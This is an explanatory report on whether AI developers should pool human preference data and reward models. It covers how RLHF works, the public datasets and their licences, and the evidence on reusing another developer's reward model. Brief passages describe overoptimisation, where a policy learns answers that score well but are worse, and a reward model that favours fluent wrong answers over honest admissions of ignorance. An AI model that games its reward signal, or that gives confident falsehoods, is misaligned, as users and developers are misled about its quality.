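# Sharing preference data and reward models between AI developers

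## Preference data, reward models and the proposal to share them

Developers, meaning the companies, university groups and public bodies that train AI models, usually build a language model in two stages. In the first, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably do what users ask. The second stage shapes how the model behaves, and much of that work depends on human judgement: people compare answers the model produced, and the developer records which ones they preferred. These records are usually called preference data. A developer can use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by predicting how much people would prefer it. Preference data and reward models are standard tools of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend.

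Developers mostly pay for their own preference data and reward models, and keep them private. Since 2022 some researchers have argued for pooling them, saying this would speed up progress on alignment and let outsiders see what developers are training their models to value. The strength of that argument depends a good deal on how the data and reward models are made.

### How judgements become data

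A preference record consists of a prompt, two or more answers, and a judgement of which answer is better. Lambert gives an example in *Lecture 2* of an online course on the subject. The prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One answer explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically just physics. An annotator picks the first. The method works because judging is easier than writing, and many people who could not write a good poem can tell which of two poems is better.

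*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this at scale. Hired workers chatted with a language model and saw two replies at every turn. They chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. In a separate exercise, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply. Workers could also mark how strong their preference was. The researchers dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The first batch contained 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

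Anthropic largely let its workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, while OpenAI gave its workers detailed written instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, based on a screening test, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the final round of testing, OpenAI told contractors that a truthful and harmless answer should usually beat a more helpful one. The exception was when one answer was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not a high-stakes one such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, contractors were to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

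When the same team labelled the training data, though, it was told to put helpfulness first. The same people could therefore have ranked the same two answers in opposite ways, depending on which instructions they were given. Anyone who uses another developer's preference data inherits such choices, and Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* that outsiders normally never see the instructions.

The judgements are also noisy. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own workers about 63% of the time, while chance agreement would be 50%. Preferences are also relative to the answers offered. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that both answers in a pair may be wrong, in which case the data shows only which was less bad. The answers usually come from the model being trained or a close relative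 of it, which makes the data "on-policy". Lambert considers this important for good results, and it is a concern for anyone who wants to use the data to train a different model.

Developers now use AI models as well as people to make the comparisons. Where a computer can check an answer, as in much of mathematics, they can also create pairs automatically from a correct solution and an incorrect one.

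### From judgements to a score

A reward model begins as a language model. The developer removes the final layer, which would predict the next word, and replaces it with one that outputs a single number. Training then relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning comparisons into scores. If the reward model gives the first answer a score of *a* and the second a score of *b*, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that a person prefers the first at

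P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)) is about 0.82, so the reward model in effect predicts an 82% chance that an annotator will choose the first answer.

Training compares that prediction with what the annotator did. The penalty, or loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the annotator actually chose:

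loss = −ln P(chosen answer preferred)

The loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.20, if the annotator chose the first answer, and about 1.70 if they chose the second, which the model gave only an 18% chance. A model that gave both answers the same score would have a loss of 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average loss over the dataset, which raises the scores of answers like those people chose and lowers the scores of answers like those they rejected. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, so each prompt yielded 6 to 36 pairs to learn from.

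The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same 82%. A score of 2.0 from one developer's reward model therefore cannot be compared directly with a 2.0 from another's. Bai and colleagues warn against comparing raw scores across reward models, and they subtract each model's average score on a common set of examples before making comparisons. A pool of many reward models would need a similar common reference.

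Ouyang and colleagues tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose judgments were not in the training data. They split their contractors into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the contractors they had been trained on. The small drop is encouraging and shows that a reward model can carry over to new people. But the unseen group had the same employer and instructions and judged the same models' answers, so the experiment does not show whether a reward model would carry over to a new developer.

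Lambert calls the Bradley-Terry formula a useful approximation. The formula assumes that one number can represent everything a person likes or dislikes in an answer, so accuracy, tone, length and politeness all trade off on a single scale.

### What developers do with the score

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-N, which requires no further training. The developer has a model generate N answers to a prompt, scores each one with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring answer. This takes more computing time, because the model generates N answers for every one delivered. With best-of-N, a developer who obtained another developer's reward model could apply it to its own model's answers straight away.

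Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds the preference into the model. Ouyang and colleagues did it in three steps. Contractors first wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, to imitate them. Next came the comparisons and the reward model. In the last step the imitating model, now called the policy, produced answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. In outline, the algorithm maximises

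average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance measures how far the policy's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of the model it started as, and β sets how heavily that movement counts against it. The second term is there because a policy under too much pressure finds answers that score well and are in fact worse, a failure known as overoptimisation.

RLHF became famous because OpenAI's contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

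A finding like that requires an evaluation, which is a set of prompts or tasks, and a way of scoring the answers, that a developer uses to measure a model. Unlike training data, an evaluation should not change the model. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose prompts appeared nowhere in the training data, because a model can do well on questions it has practised without being any better in general. The same preference records can be used to train a reward model or to test one, but once they have been used for training, they are not much use for testing.

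### The proposal

Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic made an early case for sharing in their paper, under the heading "Alignment Data as a Public Good". They suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise might create a high-quality set of human preferences for all developers to train and test on. A wider range of people could then have a say in how AI models should behave, which private companies were deciding out of public view. The researchers argued that knowledge about alignment was of little use while separate organisations kept it to themselves. They also warned that overall safety could fall if alignment became tied to commercial moats, the advantages that protect a firm from competitors. Anthropic released its helpfulness data alongside the paper.

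*On the Importance of Open Sourcing Reward Models*, posted on the forum LessWrong in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's debut, argues that leading companies should publish their reward models as well as the data behind them. Its main claims are that doing so is imperative for building safe AI and that the companies could still compete afterwards. Both claims rest on the view that a model's capabilities come from its size and its first stage of training, while its alignment comes from later tuning that draws out those capabilities in ways people like. The author reasons that safety improves when alignment advances faster relative to capabilities, and that sharing reward models should help alignment without helping capabilities much.

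Most of the post's argument concerns the alignment tax, which is whatever a developer spends or gives up to make an AI system aligned. The post takes its terms from Jan Leike, one of the leaders of the InstructGPT work. His *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates a performance tax (the aligned model does worse at some task), a development tax (the researchers, computing and annotators that alignment requires) and a time-to-deployment tax (the delay before release). These taxes matter because a company in a competitive market may skip a safety method that makes its product worse, more expensive or slower to release. Leike's example is OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with tighter safety restrictions than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less adoption, though he adds that the products also differed in other ways.

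The post's author argues that publishing a reward model would let every developer match the performance of the best, and that the company publishing it would also benefit because outside specialists would improve it. At the time, ChatGPT miscounted syllables in haiku, perhaps because few of its annotators were poets, and the author expected the lack of specialist annotators to become a more serious problem as models took on new mathematics and research. The author also doubts that the performance tax exists, because people strongly preferred the small InstructGPT model to one a hundred times its size.

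The evidence on that last point is better than the post's use of it. InstructGPT did get worse at some reading and translation tests, but the researchers recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary text back into the training. Bai and colleagues found that RLHF harmed their small models on standard tests and mostly helped their large ones. So for large models the alignment tax looks low and may well be negative. But in each case the company used a reward model built for its own models, so these results don't show what a borrowed reward model would do.

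The post discusses cost and delay only briefly. It argues that if one company publishes its reward model, others can build theirs for free, and the publisher gets free contributions, as firms do with open software such as PyTorch. Leike's figures give a sense of the possible savings. Leike guessed that InstructGPT cost between 5% and 20% as much to develop as GPT-3, and reported that the whole process took about nine months the first time and about three once the team could reuse its data and code. This favours sharing, since other developers might save time by reusing the same things. However, Leike lists seven steps, from collecting prompts to the final human evaluation, and a ready-made reward model would replace only two of them, collecting comparisons and training on them. Leike also expected current techniques to fail at some point as models grew more capable, in which case speeding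 up the current process would not speed up whatever replaced it.

Another argument for making reward models public, separate from cost, is that outsiders could look for their flaws and for the values built into them. In practice this means giving a reward model pairs of answers and seeing which one scores higher, as Anthropic's researchers did with their own. In one pair, about American presidential elections, the reward model strongly preferred a fluent answer with errors to an honest one that admitted ignorance. This is useful to know about a model whose scores shape a product, but at most companies only employees can find it out. A few months after the post, Interconnects' *Growing needs for accessing state-of-the-art reward models* made a more modest request on similar grounds, that OpenAI, Anthropic or another leading company let researchers query its reward models remotely. A company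 could therefore allow inspection without publishing its reward models.

The author thinks companies that published their preference data and reward models could still compete, because training the largest models takes computing power and expertise that few possess, and because no company could hire as many experts as an open project would attract. The second reason has weakened in mathematics, where automatic checking now does some of the work the author expected experts to do. The argument is also in tension with the author's insistence that alignment makes a model much more useful. If it does, a good reward model is a commercial asset, and the better it is, the more a company gives up by publishing it.

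Readers of the post raised other doubts. One feared that less careful developers would overoptimise against a published reward model and provoke a backlash. The same reader also feared that people would learn to write misleading text that scored well, much as website owners game search engines. The author conceded the second point and suggested publishing one reward model for training while keeping another hidden for testing.

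### The six premises

Taken together, these arguments for pooling rest on six premises.

1. The materials carry over between developers. A reward model that learned from one model's answers has to score another's well, and judgements made under one company's instructions have to suit a company that might have written different ones.
2. More of them would make models safer. If the trouble lies elsewhere, for instance in errors too subtle for annotators to notice, then further comparisons of the same kind will not fix it.
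3. Developers left alone supply too little. This is not obvious, since a company that profits from RLHF already has a reason to pay for preference data.
4. A contributor gains more than it loses. Otherwise the developers with the best material have the least reason to join.
5. Pooling has sped research elsewhere. This is an argument from analogy, and it counts for as much as the other field resembles AI development.
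6. The harms of openness are smaller than the gains. The 2023 post holds that a reward model adds little to what a language model can already do, so that publishing one is far safer than publishing the language model itself.

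## What is already public and what developers keep private

A lot of preference data is already free to download. Anthropic published a large set in 2022, and since then universities, volunteers, the chipmaker NVIDIA and the French government have added others. The value of a new shared pool therefore depends on what it would add to these sets. The public sets differ widely in who judged the answers and in what other developers are allowed to do with the data.

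### The main public datasets

| Dataset | Maker | Size | Who judged | Languages | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Anthropic | 169,550 comparisons | Paid workers | English | MIT |
| OpenAssistant (2023) | Volunteer project | 161,443 messages, 461,292 ratings | Volunteers | 35 | Apache 2.0 |
| UltraFeedback (2023) | Academic team | 64,000 prompts, four answers each | GPT-4 | English | OpenAI's terms can limit commercial use |
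| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | Peking University | About 83,000 pairs | Human annotators | English | CC BY-NC 4.0 (non-commercial) |
| HelpSteer2-Preference (2024) | NVIDIA | 7,118 pairs | Paid annotators | English | CC BY 4.0 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference (2025) | NVIDIA | 40,476 comparisons | Paid annotators, many of them specialists | English and 13 others | CC BY 4.0 |
| Arena releases (2023, 2025) | Arena | 33,000 and 140,000 conversations | Website users | Over 100 in the 2025 release | Each model's own terms cover its answers (2023 release) |
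| compar:IA (2024 onwards) | French government | Over 250,000 votes | Website users | 89% French | Etalab 2.0, but no training on proprietary models' answers |

MIT, Apache 2.0, CC BY 4.0 and Etalab 2.0 are standard open licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use, on light conditions such as crediting the source.

HH-RLHF (for "helpful and harmless") contains the comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. *Pref-CTRL* (2026), a paper on aligning models by editing their internal representations, calls it one of the most popular datasets in the field. In OpenAssistant, people both wrote and rated the answers. It contains more than 10,000 fully annotated conversation trees, each branching from one opening prompt into alternative replies, according to *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026).

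For UltraFeedback, a mix of open and proprietary models answered each prompt, and GPT-4 rather than a person judged the answers on criteria such as helpfulness and honesty (*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, 2026). Using GPT-4 is much cheaper than hiring people, but any developer who trains on its judgments inherits its mistakes. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) notes that GPT-4 picked the right answer only 86% of the time on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, and that it tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it.

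For *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA went back to paid annotators and checked them more closely. Three to five people judged most pairs. NVIDIA kept the three judgements closest to one another, discarded the 10% of tasks where even those three were far apart, and then dropped another 22% where the average was a tie. This removed roughly three in ten of the tasks it had paid for. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88, though some of that rise is automatic because the filter removes disagreements.

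The extra care seems to have produced better data. The same researchers report that reward models built from Meta's Llama-3-70B and trained on HH-RLHF or OpenAssistant scored no better than 60% on a set of hard comparisons, where guessing would score 50%. The same model trained on the much smaller HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. NVIDIA was testing its own dataset, but it used a test made elsewhere, and the gap is large. The total number of comparisons in the table is therefore a poor measure of how much useful material is public.

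HelpSteer3-Preference is larger and covers harder subjects. More than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions took part. They needed a relevant degree to judge science answers and experience as software engineers to judge code.

For PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators recorded which of two answers was more helpful and, separately, which was safer. The dataset also groups harms into categories. These labels let researchers run experiments that a single overall preference would not allow. For example, in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained models on the cybercrime examples and tested them on violence and physical harm.

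Two of the projects in the table collect judgements from the public. On Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. In 2023, Arena released 33,000 of these conversations from more than 13,000 users. LMArena (2025) released another 140,000, slightly more than half of them in English.

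The largest recent addition comes from a French government website that works much like Arena. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the site had gathered over 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes by February 2026. Users are unpaid and need no account. Before publication, an AI filter removes any conversation that seems to contain personal data, about 5% of the total. The site fills a gap, since only 1.5% of conversations in one of the best-known Arena datasets were in French. However, schools and universities use it widely, so its votes probably come disproportionately from young people, and almost a third of its prompts concern science or education. Reuse so far looks modest. Of the 25 people who had requested the data and answered the team's survey, about a third had mostly used it to train models.

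Researchers built two other public sets, PRISM and Meta's Community Alignment, mainly to study how preferences differ between people.

### Why the sets are hard to combine

The prompt, the answers and the judgement in a preference record often come from different people and companies. A publisher can license only the rights it holds, so a dataset's licence does not always determine what a developer may do with the data.

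The French data is released under Etalab 2.0, an open licence, but Termignon and colleagues warn that users may analyse and evaluate answers from proprietary models and some open-weight ones (models whose files anyone can download) but not train on them. The French site offers 104 models, 29 of them proprietary. A reward model learns from both answers in a pair, so one restricted answer rules out the whole comparison for training. Arena likewise told users of its 2023 release to follow the terms of whichever model wrote each answer.

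A university can merge PKU-SafeRLHF, which has a non-commercial clause, with HelpSteer3-Preference and train a research model on both. A company that sells access to its models would first need permission from Peking University. A merged dataset allows only the uses that all its parts allow, so one non-commercial set rules out using the whole collection in a commercial product.

Bans on training competing models are a more awkward problem for a pool. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' outputs to develop competing models, and GPT-4's judgements in UltraFeedback are such outputs. The clause may pose little risk to an academic studying reward models, but many members of a pool of AI developers would be OpenAI's competitors, whom the clause is meant to restrict.

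Wang and colleagues compared nine public preference datasets, including their own. They rated all five with purely human labels as fit for commercial use and gave a lower rating to the four that contain AI labels. One of those four is Skywork's, which merges several earlier datasets.

Avoiding these restrictions in their own work took considerable effort. They used answers only from 17 models whose terms permitted commercial use, and signed a contract with the French company Mistral so that they could publish answers from two of its models. Many of their prompts came from real conversations with ChatGPT, so they replaced ChatGPT's earlier replies with ones from the permitted models. This made some conversations read unnaturally, although they judged such cases rare after checking about a hundred. The resulting dataset complies with the models' terms, but it contains no answers from ChatGPT,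 Claude or Gemini, and the models it does include were the ones popular in August 2024.

Each reward model starts as a language model, so the language model's licence terms also apply to it. Anyone may use NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data commercially, but the reward model NVIDIA trained on that data and published comes under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, because NVIDIA built it from a Llama model.

Because of these problems, a pool could not simply gather what is already public and give it to companies. Pooling is still possible, and developers can avoid most of the problems by agreeing on terms before they collect any data, as NVIDIA did.

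### What is missing

Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preferences for training models.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA published most of what an outsider would want: the comparisons, the annotators' written reasons, the guidelines, the filtering rules, the reward model and the finished language model. However, they started with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained on its own unpublished preference data, so only the human judgements NVIDIA added are public. Lambert's claim therefore holds, though it sets a strict standard, and a developer can still learn a lot from NVIDIA about how to collect preference data.

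The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, has made more of the process public. In September 2026 Ai2 reported that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, had used Ai2's fully open later-stage training materials to trace unwanted behaviour back to individual training examples. Supporters of openness hope for this sort of inspection, which requires the data as well as the finished model. Lambert makes no exception for Ai2, so its preference data presumably comes largely from AI judges. Lambert also says that many new teams avoid the work of collecting human data by relying entirely on AI judgements or ready-made reward models.

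### What a data contract involves

Collecting human preference data takes considerable work, and a developer usually buys the data from a vendor such as Scale AI, which recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert describes how a small contract of around $500,000 typically proceeds.

The developer first has to find a vendor with room for it. Vendors have more customers than they can serve, and they prioritize those with large budgets and well-known names. They often discount the first batches to win repeat business. Lambert says some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

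Next, the two sides agree on the annotators' instructions. Annotators for mathematics and coding are in such demand that the developer has to book them weeks ahead, and it may not be able to postpone the booking.

The comparisons arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. The developer uses the first weeks mostly for calibration, checking each batch and telling the vendor what to change, and discards a larger share of the early data than of the later data. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 rounds.

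A contract can also fail to improve the model. Annotators compare answers from the developer's own model, so the developer needs its training and testing ready before the first batch arrives, or the data becomes outdated. A team doing this for the first time may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting comparisons through the last weeks of the contract, using answers from a model it has little faith in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a finished model.

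Arena cites an outside estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. None of that data was available when Arena published its first dataset in 2023.

Lambert warns that data vendors' default terms often prohibit the buyer from releasing the data, sometimes in the fine print. A developer that decided to join a pool after buying its data might therefore have nothing it was free to contribute. Buyers can evidently get better terms, since NVIDIA bought most of its HelpSteer3 judgements from Scale AI and published them under CC BY 4.0. The time to ask for permission to release the data is before signing, when the vendor still wants the business.

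A pool could save its members only some of this expense. Much of the money goes on finding out which instructions produce useful judgements for a particular model, and a file of finished comparisons contains little of that knowledge. The instructions and the record of their revisions may be worth nearly as much to a newcomer as the data.

### What the leading developers disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the companies with the strongest models, are not known to have published the preference data, reward models or annotator instructions behind their current products. What they have released predates ChatGPT. OpenAI published human comparisons of summaries in 2020 and its annotator instructions for InstructGPT around the time it announced the model in January 2022. Anthropic released its HH-RLHF preference data that April. In 2026, Lambert still uses the InstructGPT document as the example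 of annotator instructions.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. These show what the companies are aiming for, but the companies don't publish the comparisons or the scores with them, so outsiders can't check how closely the training followed the documents. Lambert notes that outsiders also don't know how the latest models divide their training between human and AI judgements. In 2025, Wang and colleagues pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, despite having some of the best AI judges available.

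NVIDIA is the main exception among large companies. Besides the HelpSteer datasets, it has continued to release reward models, and NVIDIA (2026) describes its Nemotron models as coming with open weights, training data and recipes. NVIDIA makes most of its money from selling chips to other developers, which may help explain why it shares so much.

Arena publishes only part of the data it collects from public voting. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, reported that Arena had collected over 3.5 million votes by September 2025. The 140,000 conversations released that summer amount to about 4% of that. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised to publish every vote behind its public leaderboard from July 2025, but only some of the prompts and answers. Votes without the text are enough to recalculate the rankings but not to train a reward model, which needs the answers as input.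 By April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, promised only a fraction of the data. According to the same policy, Arena gives conversation data to companies testing unreleased models on the site, to help them improve those models. Those companies can therefore see data that is not available to outside researchers.

Outside researchers have to work with the data available to them. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, October 2026) tested a method for learning individual users' preferences on four datasets. One used simulated users and machine-written answers. The other three were HelpSteer2, the Chatbot Arena data and OpenAI's then six-year-old comparisons of summaries.

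## Whether preference data and reward models work for a developer who did not make them

A shared pool is useful only if one developer's material works for another. The evidence for preference data is fairly good. Once somebody has checked the labels, the same data improves models from many families. Reward models are less dependable. Another developer's reward model does well at best-of-N, but in RLHF it sometimes works and sometimes barely improves the policy, and its benchmark scores don't predict which.

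### Merging public datasets

Researchers at Skywork AI, part of the Chinese company Kunlun, in effect tried out pooling preference data by merging 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*).

Merging datasets achieved little by itself. The researchers trained one reward model on each of 39 popular public datasets and another on all of them combined. The model trained on the combined data averaged 68.9 over seven benchmarks, while the best model trained on a single dataset averaged 69.4. Ai2 had put that dataset together for a small model of its own. Adding more data did not help either. In an early version of the project, the team added 12 million unchecked pairs to a small, carefully checked seed set, and the resulting reward model was no better than the one they had started with.

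An earlier paper, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024), had similar findings. It compared four public datasets and found that 10,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF could train a better reward model than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The best dataset also varied by task, with UltraFeedback leading on chat, HH-RLHF on reasoning and PKU-SafeRLHF on safety, regardless of sample size.

In one of their experiments, they flipped 30% of the labels at random, and the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their accuracy. This result may not hold for mistakes that many annotators or AI judges have in common, because those don't partly cancel out the way random mistakes do. The flipping also moved the reward models' predictions towards 50%, which means that the difference in score between good and bad answers shrank, and accuracy doesn't measure that damage.

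### How Skywork cleaned the data

The cleaning had two stages. In the first, people judged a limited number of pairs. They had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI model run any code, but they made the final decision themselves and dropped a pair if they could not tell which answer was better. Several AI models then labelled more pairs, and for each one they were shown up to eight similar pairs that people had already judged. The researchers trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and next labelled pairs similar to those it got wrong. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

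The second stage filtered the remaining tens of millions of pairs without human judgement. The researchers now had two reward models, one trained only on human-checked labels. They kept a pair if its published label agreed with that model and with either the other reward model or the AI judges. This left 26 million pairs.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on those pairs averaged 85.8 across the seven benchmarks and beat every earlier open reward model on each of them. The best earlier one averaged 73.8 and was almost nine times as large. Training on 290,000 cleaned pairs was enough to pass the old record, so the quantity of data was not the main reason for the improvement.

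The 14 million discarded pairs were also useful, because many of their labels were backwards. The researchers reversed these labels and showed a sample to people, who agreed with the reversed version 92% of the time. A reward model that was also trained on the reversed pairs averaged 88.6.

Most of the improvement depended on people. In an experiment on the first round, filtering by AI alone raised the average by 0.1 points, which could be due to chance. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points. With notes on what the user probably wanted and how to judge that kind of task, they added 1.1, and with the full protocol, including search engines and AI assistants, they added 3.2. Over all eight rounds, AI filtering looked somewhat more useful, reaching 74.2 compared with 72.2 for unfiltered data. The human-guided version, with wrong labels reversed, reached 83.0.

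The human work was also fairly cheap. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 judgements a week for about nine months, at 10 to 70 cents each. That comes to roughly 100,000 judgements for less than $100,000, compared with the $500,000 that a developer might spend on a small data contract. One round of cleaning could serve every member of a pool, so members would not each have to pay for their own.

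The results favour clear-cut cases. The annotators prioritised objective, uncontroversial comparisons, and Liu and colleagues noticed that the pairs in benchmarks also tend to have an obvious winner. Some of the gain in benchmark scores may therefore come from removing comparisons on which people reasonably differ. This problem would be worse in a pool, because its members may have given their annotators conflicting instructions. In early experiments that the team describes as under-studied, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to learn irrelevant cues such as text formatting. A pool would therefore need to record which instructions each judgement followed.

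### Whether the same data suits different models

Skywork built its main reward models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen3. To test the data on other models, the researchers repeated the training with five from Google's Gemma family and Alibaba's older Qwen2.5. All five beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter record holder. The smallest gain was half a point, but it came from a Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, which averaged 74.0. Another team's reward model of the same size, also built from Gemma 2, averaged 65.8.

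Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, compared five public preference datasets using direct preference optimisation (DPO). This method needs no reward model. It trains the policy directly on preference pairs, making the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. They trained eight models from six families on each dataset, kept every other setting the same, and measured the results on 14 tests. Ai2's dataset, TuluDPO, gave the best results for all eight models. This is good evidence for pooling, since Ai2 made the dataset for its own Tulu models, not for Qwen or the others.

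The researchers then checked the labels with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, its preferences matched the published labels only 70–80% of the time. Some of the mismatches may be the reward model's own mistakes, but Skywork's discard rate of 35% suggests that mislabelling is a real problem.

Djuhera and colleagues used these checks, along with ratings of the prompts, to select 190,000 pairs from all five datasets. This selection, UltraMix, is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and did better on all eight models, by 1.1 to 2.5 points. They first filtered only for quality, but the resulting models were worse than TuluDPO's at programming and following instructions. To beat TuluDPO on both, the team had to add 17,000 pairs on mathematics and programming, and then 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs, for which it relaxed the quality filter slightly.

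Combining two good preference datasets can also produce a better reward model than using either alone. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) combined Ai2's preference data with an earlier, smaller set from Skywork in *RewardBench 2*, which introduces a benchmark for reward models. The combination beat either set alone for every starting model they tried. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score rose from about 64 with either set to 73.3 with both. Skywork's data helped most with safety and staying on topic, and Ai2's with factual accuracy.

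Preferences about one subject don't always carry over to another. Karouzos and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3.1 8B on people's preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. An AI judge preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries 85% of the time for Reddit posts but only 38% for news articles. The researchers then added news summaries to the earlier training stage, in which the model imitates examples, and kept the Reddit preferences the same. The figure for news rose to 68.5%.

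A developer may be able to use preferences from another field if it supplies ordinary examples from its own, which are much easier to find than comparisons. AI-made comparisons of news summaries did even better, at 78.5%, but made the model's answers more alike. The loss from moving preferences between subjects varied considerably with the model and the training method. There was little loss to begin with between engineering questions and cooking questions, which are closer subjects.

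### Borrowed reward models in best-of-N

Malik and colleagues also ran the most direct tests of whether a reward model works with a policy it was not built for. In the best-of-N test, they used Tulu 3 8B SFT, which Ai2 made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests of mathematics, programming, factual knowledge and similar skills. They then scored the answers that each of 113 reward models rated highest.

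Reward models' benchmark scores correlated strongly with these results (0.87, where 1 would be perfect). The reward models were built from various starting models, and using one other than Tulu did not seem to hurt. Three built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of Tulu's base model, did better than any of the Tulu-based ones tested alongside them. A developer can therefore reasonably choose a reward model for best-of-N from a leaderboard.

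A developer with a strong model would probably benefit less on tests like these. The researchers chose a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, which left the reward models little to choose between. The tests also had answers that most people would agree on. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) covers cases where the best answer depends on the user. Its rankings had correlations of only 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with RLHF results, and other benchmarks did worse. Correlations that low would give a developer little help in predicting which reward model will work best, although the paper calls its benchmark a faithful predictor.

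### Borrowed reward models in RLHF

For the RLHF test, Malik and colleagues trained the policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, 17 times, each time with a different reward model, and measured the results on nine tests. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1.

| Reward model built from | Preference data it learned from | Benchmark score | Best-of-N result | Result after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B (nine reward models) | Ai2's, alone or with Skywork's | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
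| Tulu 3 8B (three, made poor on purpose) | Ai2's, with labels flipped | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B (two) | Skywork's only | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (three) | Ai2's, alone or with Skywork's | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, raised the policy's score by less than half a point, while one that scored only 49.8 raised it by six points because it came from the policy's own lineage. All nine well-matched reward models brought the policy's score to about 60, almost regardless of their own benchmark scores.

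The prompts also mattered. The researchers took their RLHF prompts from Ai2's preference data, and the two Tulu-based reward models trained only on Skywork's data did worse than the nine well-matched ones, though better than the Llama-based ones. The gap remained when the researchers tried a smaller β, the penalty on how far the policy moves.

This result is worrying for a pool because the models were so closely related. Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were both built from the same Meta base model and differ only in their later training, so Malik and colleagues use "lineage" more narrowly than usual. If a reward model fails with a model so similar to the one it was built from, it might do even worse with another company's model.

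Skywork's results suggest that, in its runs, the quality of a reward model mattered more than whether it came from the same family as the model being trained. Liu and colleagues used their Llama-based reward model to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which is not based on Llama. Its average on four tests of chat ability rose from 40.0 to 52.3, slightly above that of the version Alibaba released. A smaller reward model built from Qwen3 raised the average only to 50.2. The Qwen3-based reward model also improved a Llama policy from 33.2 to 38.2, while an older Llama-based reward model made it worse.

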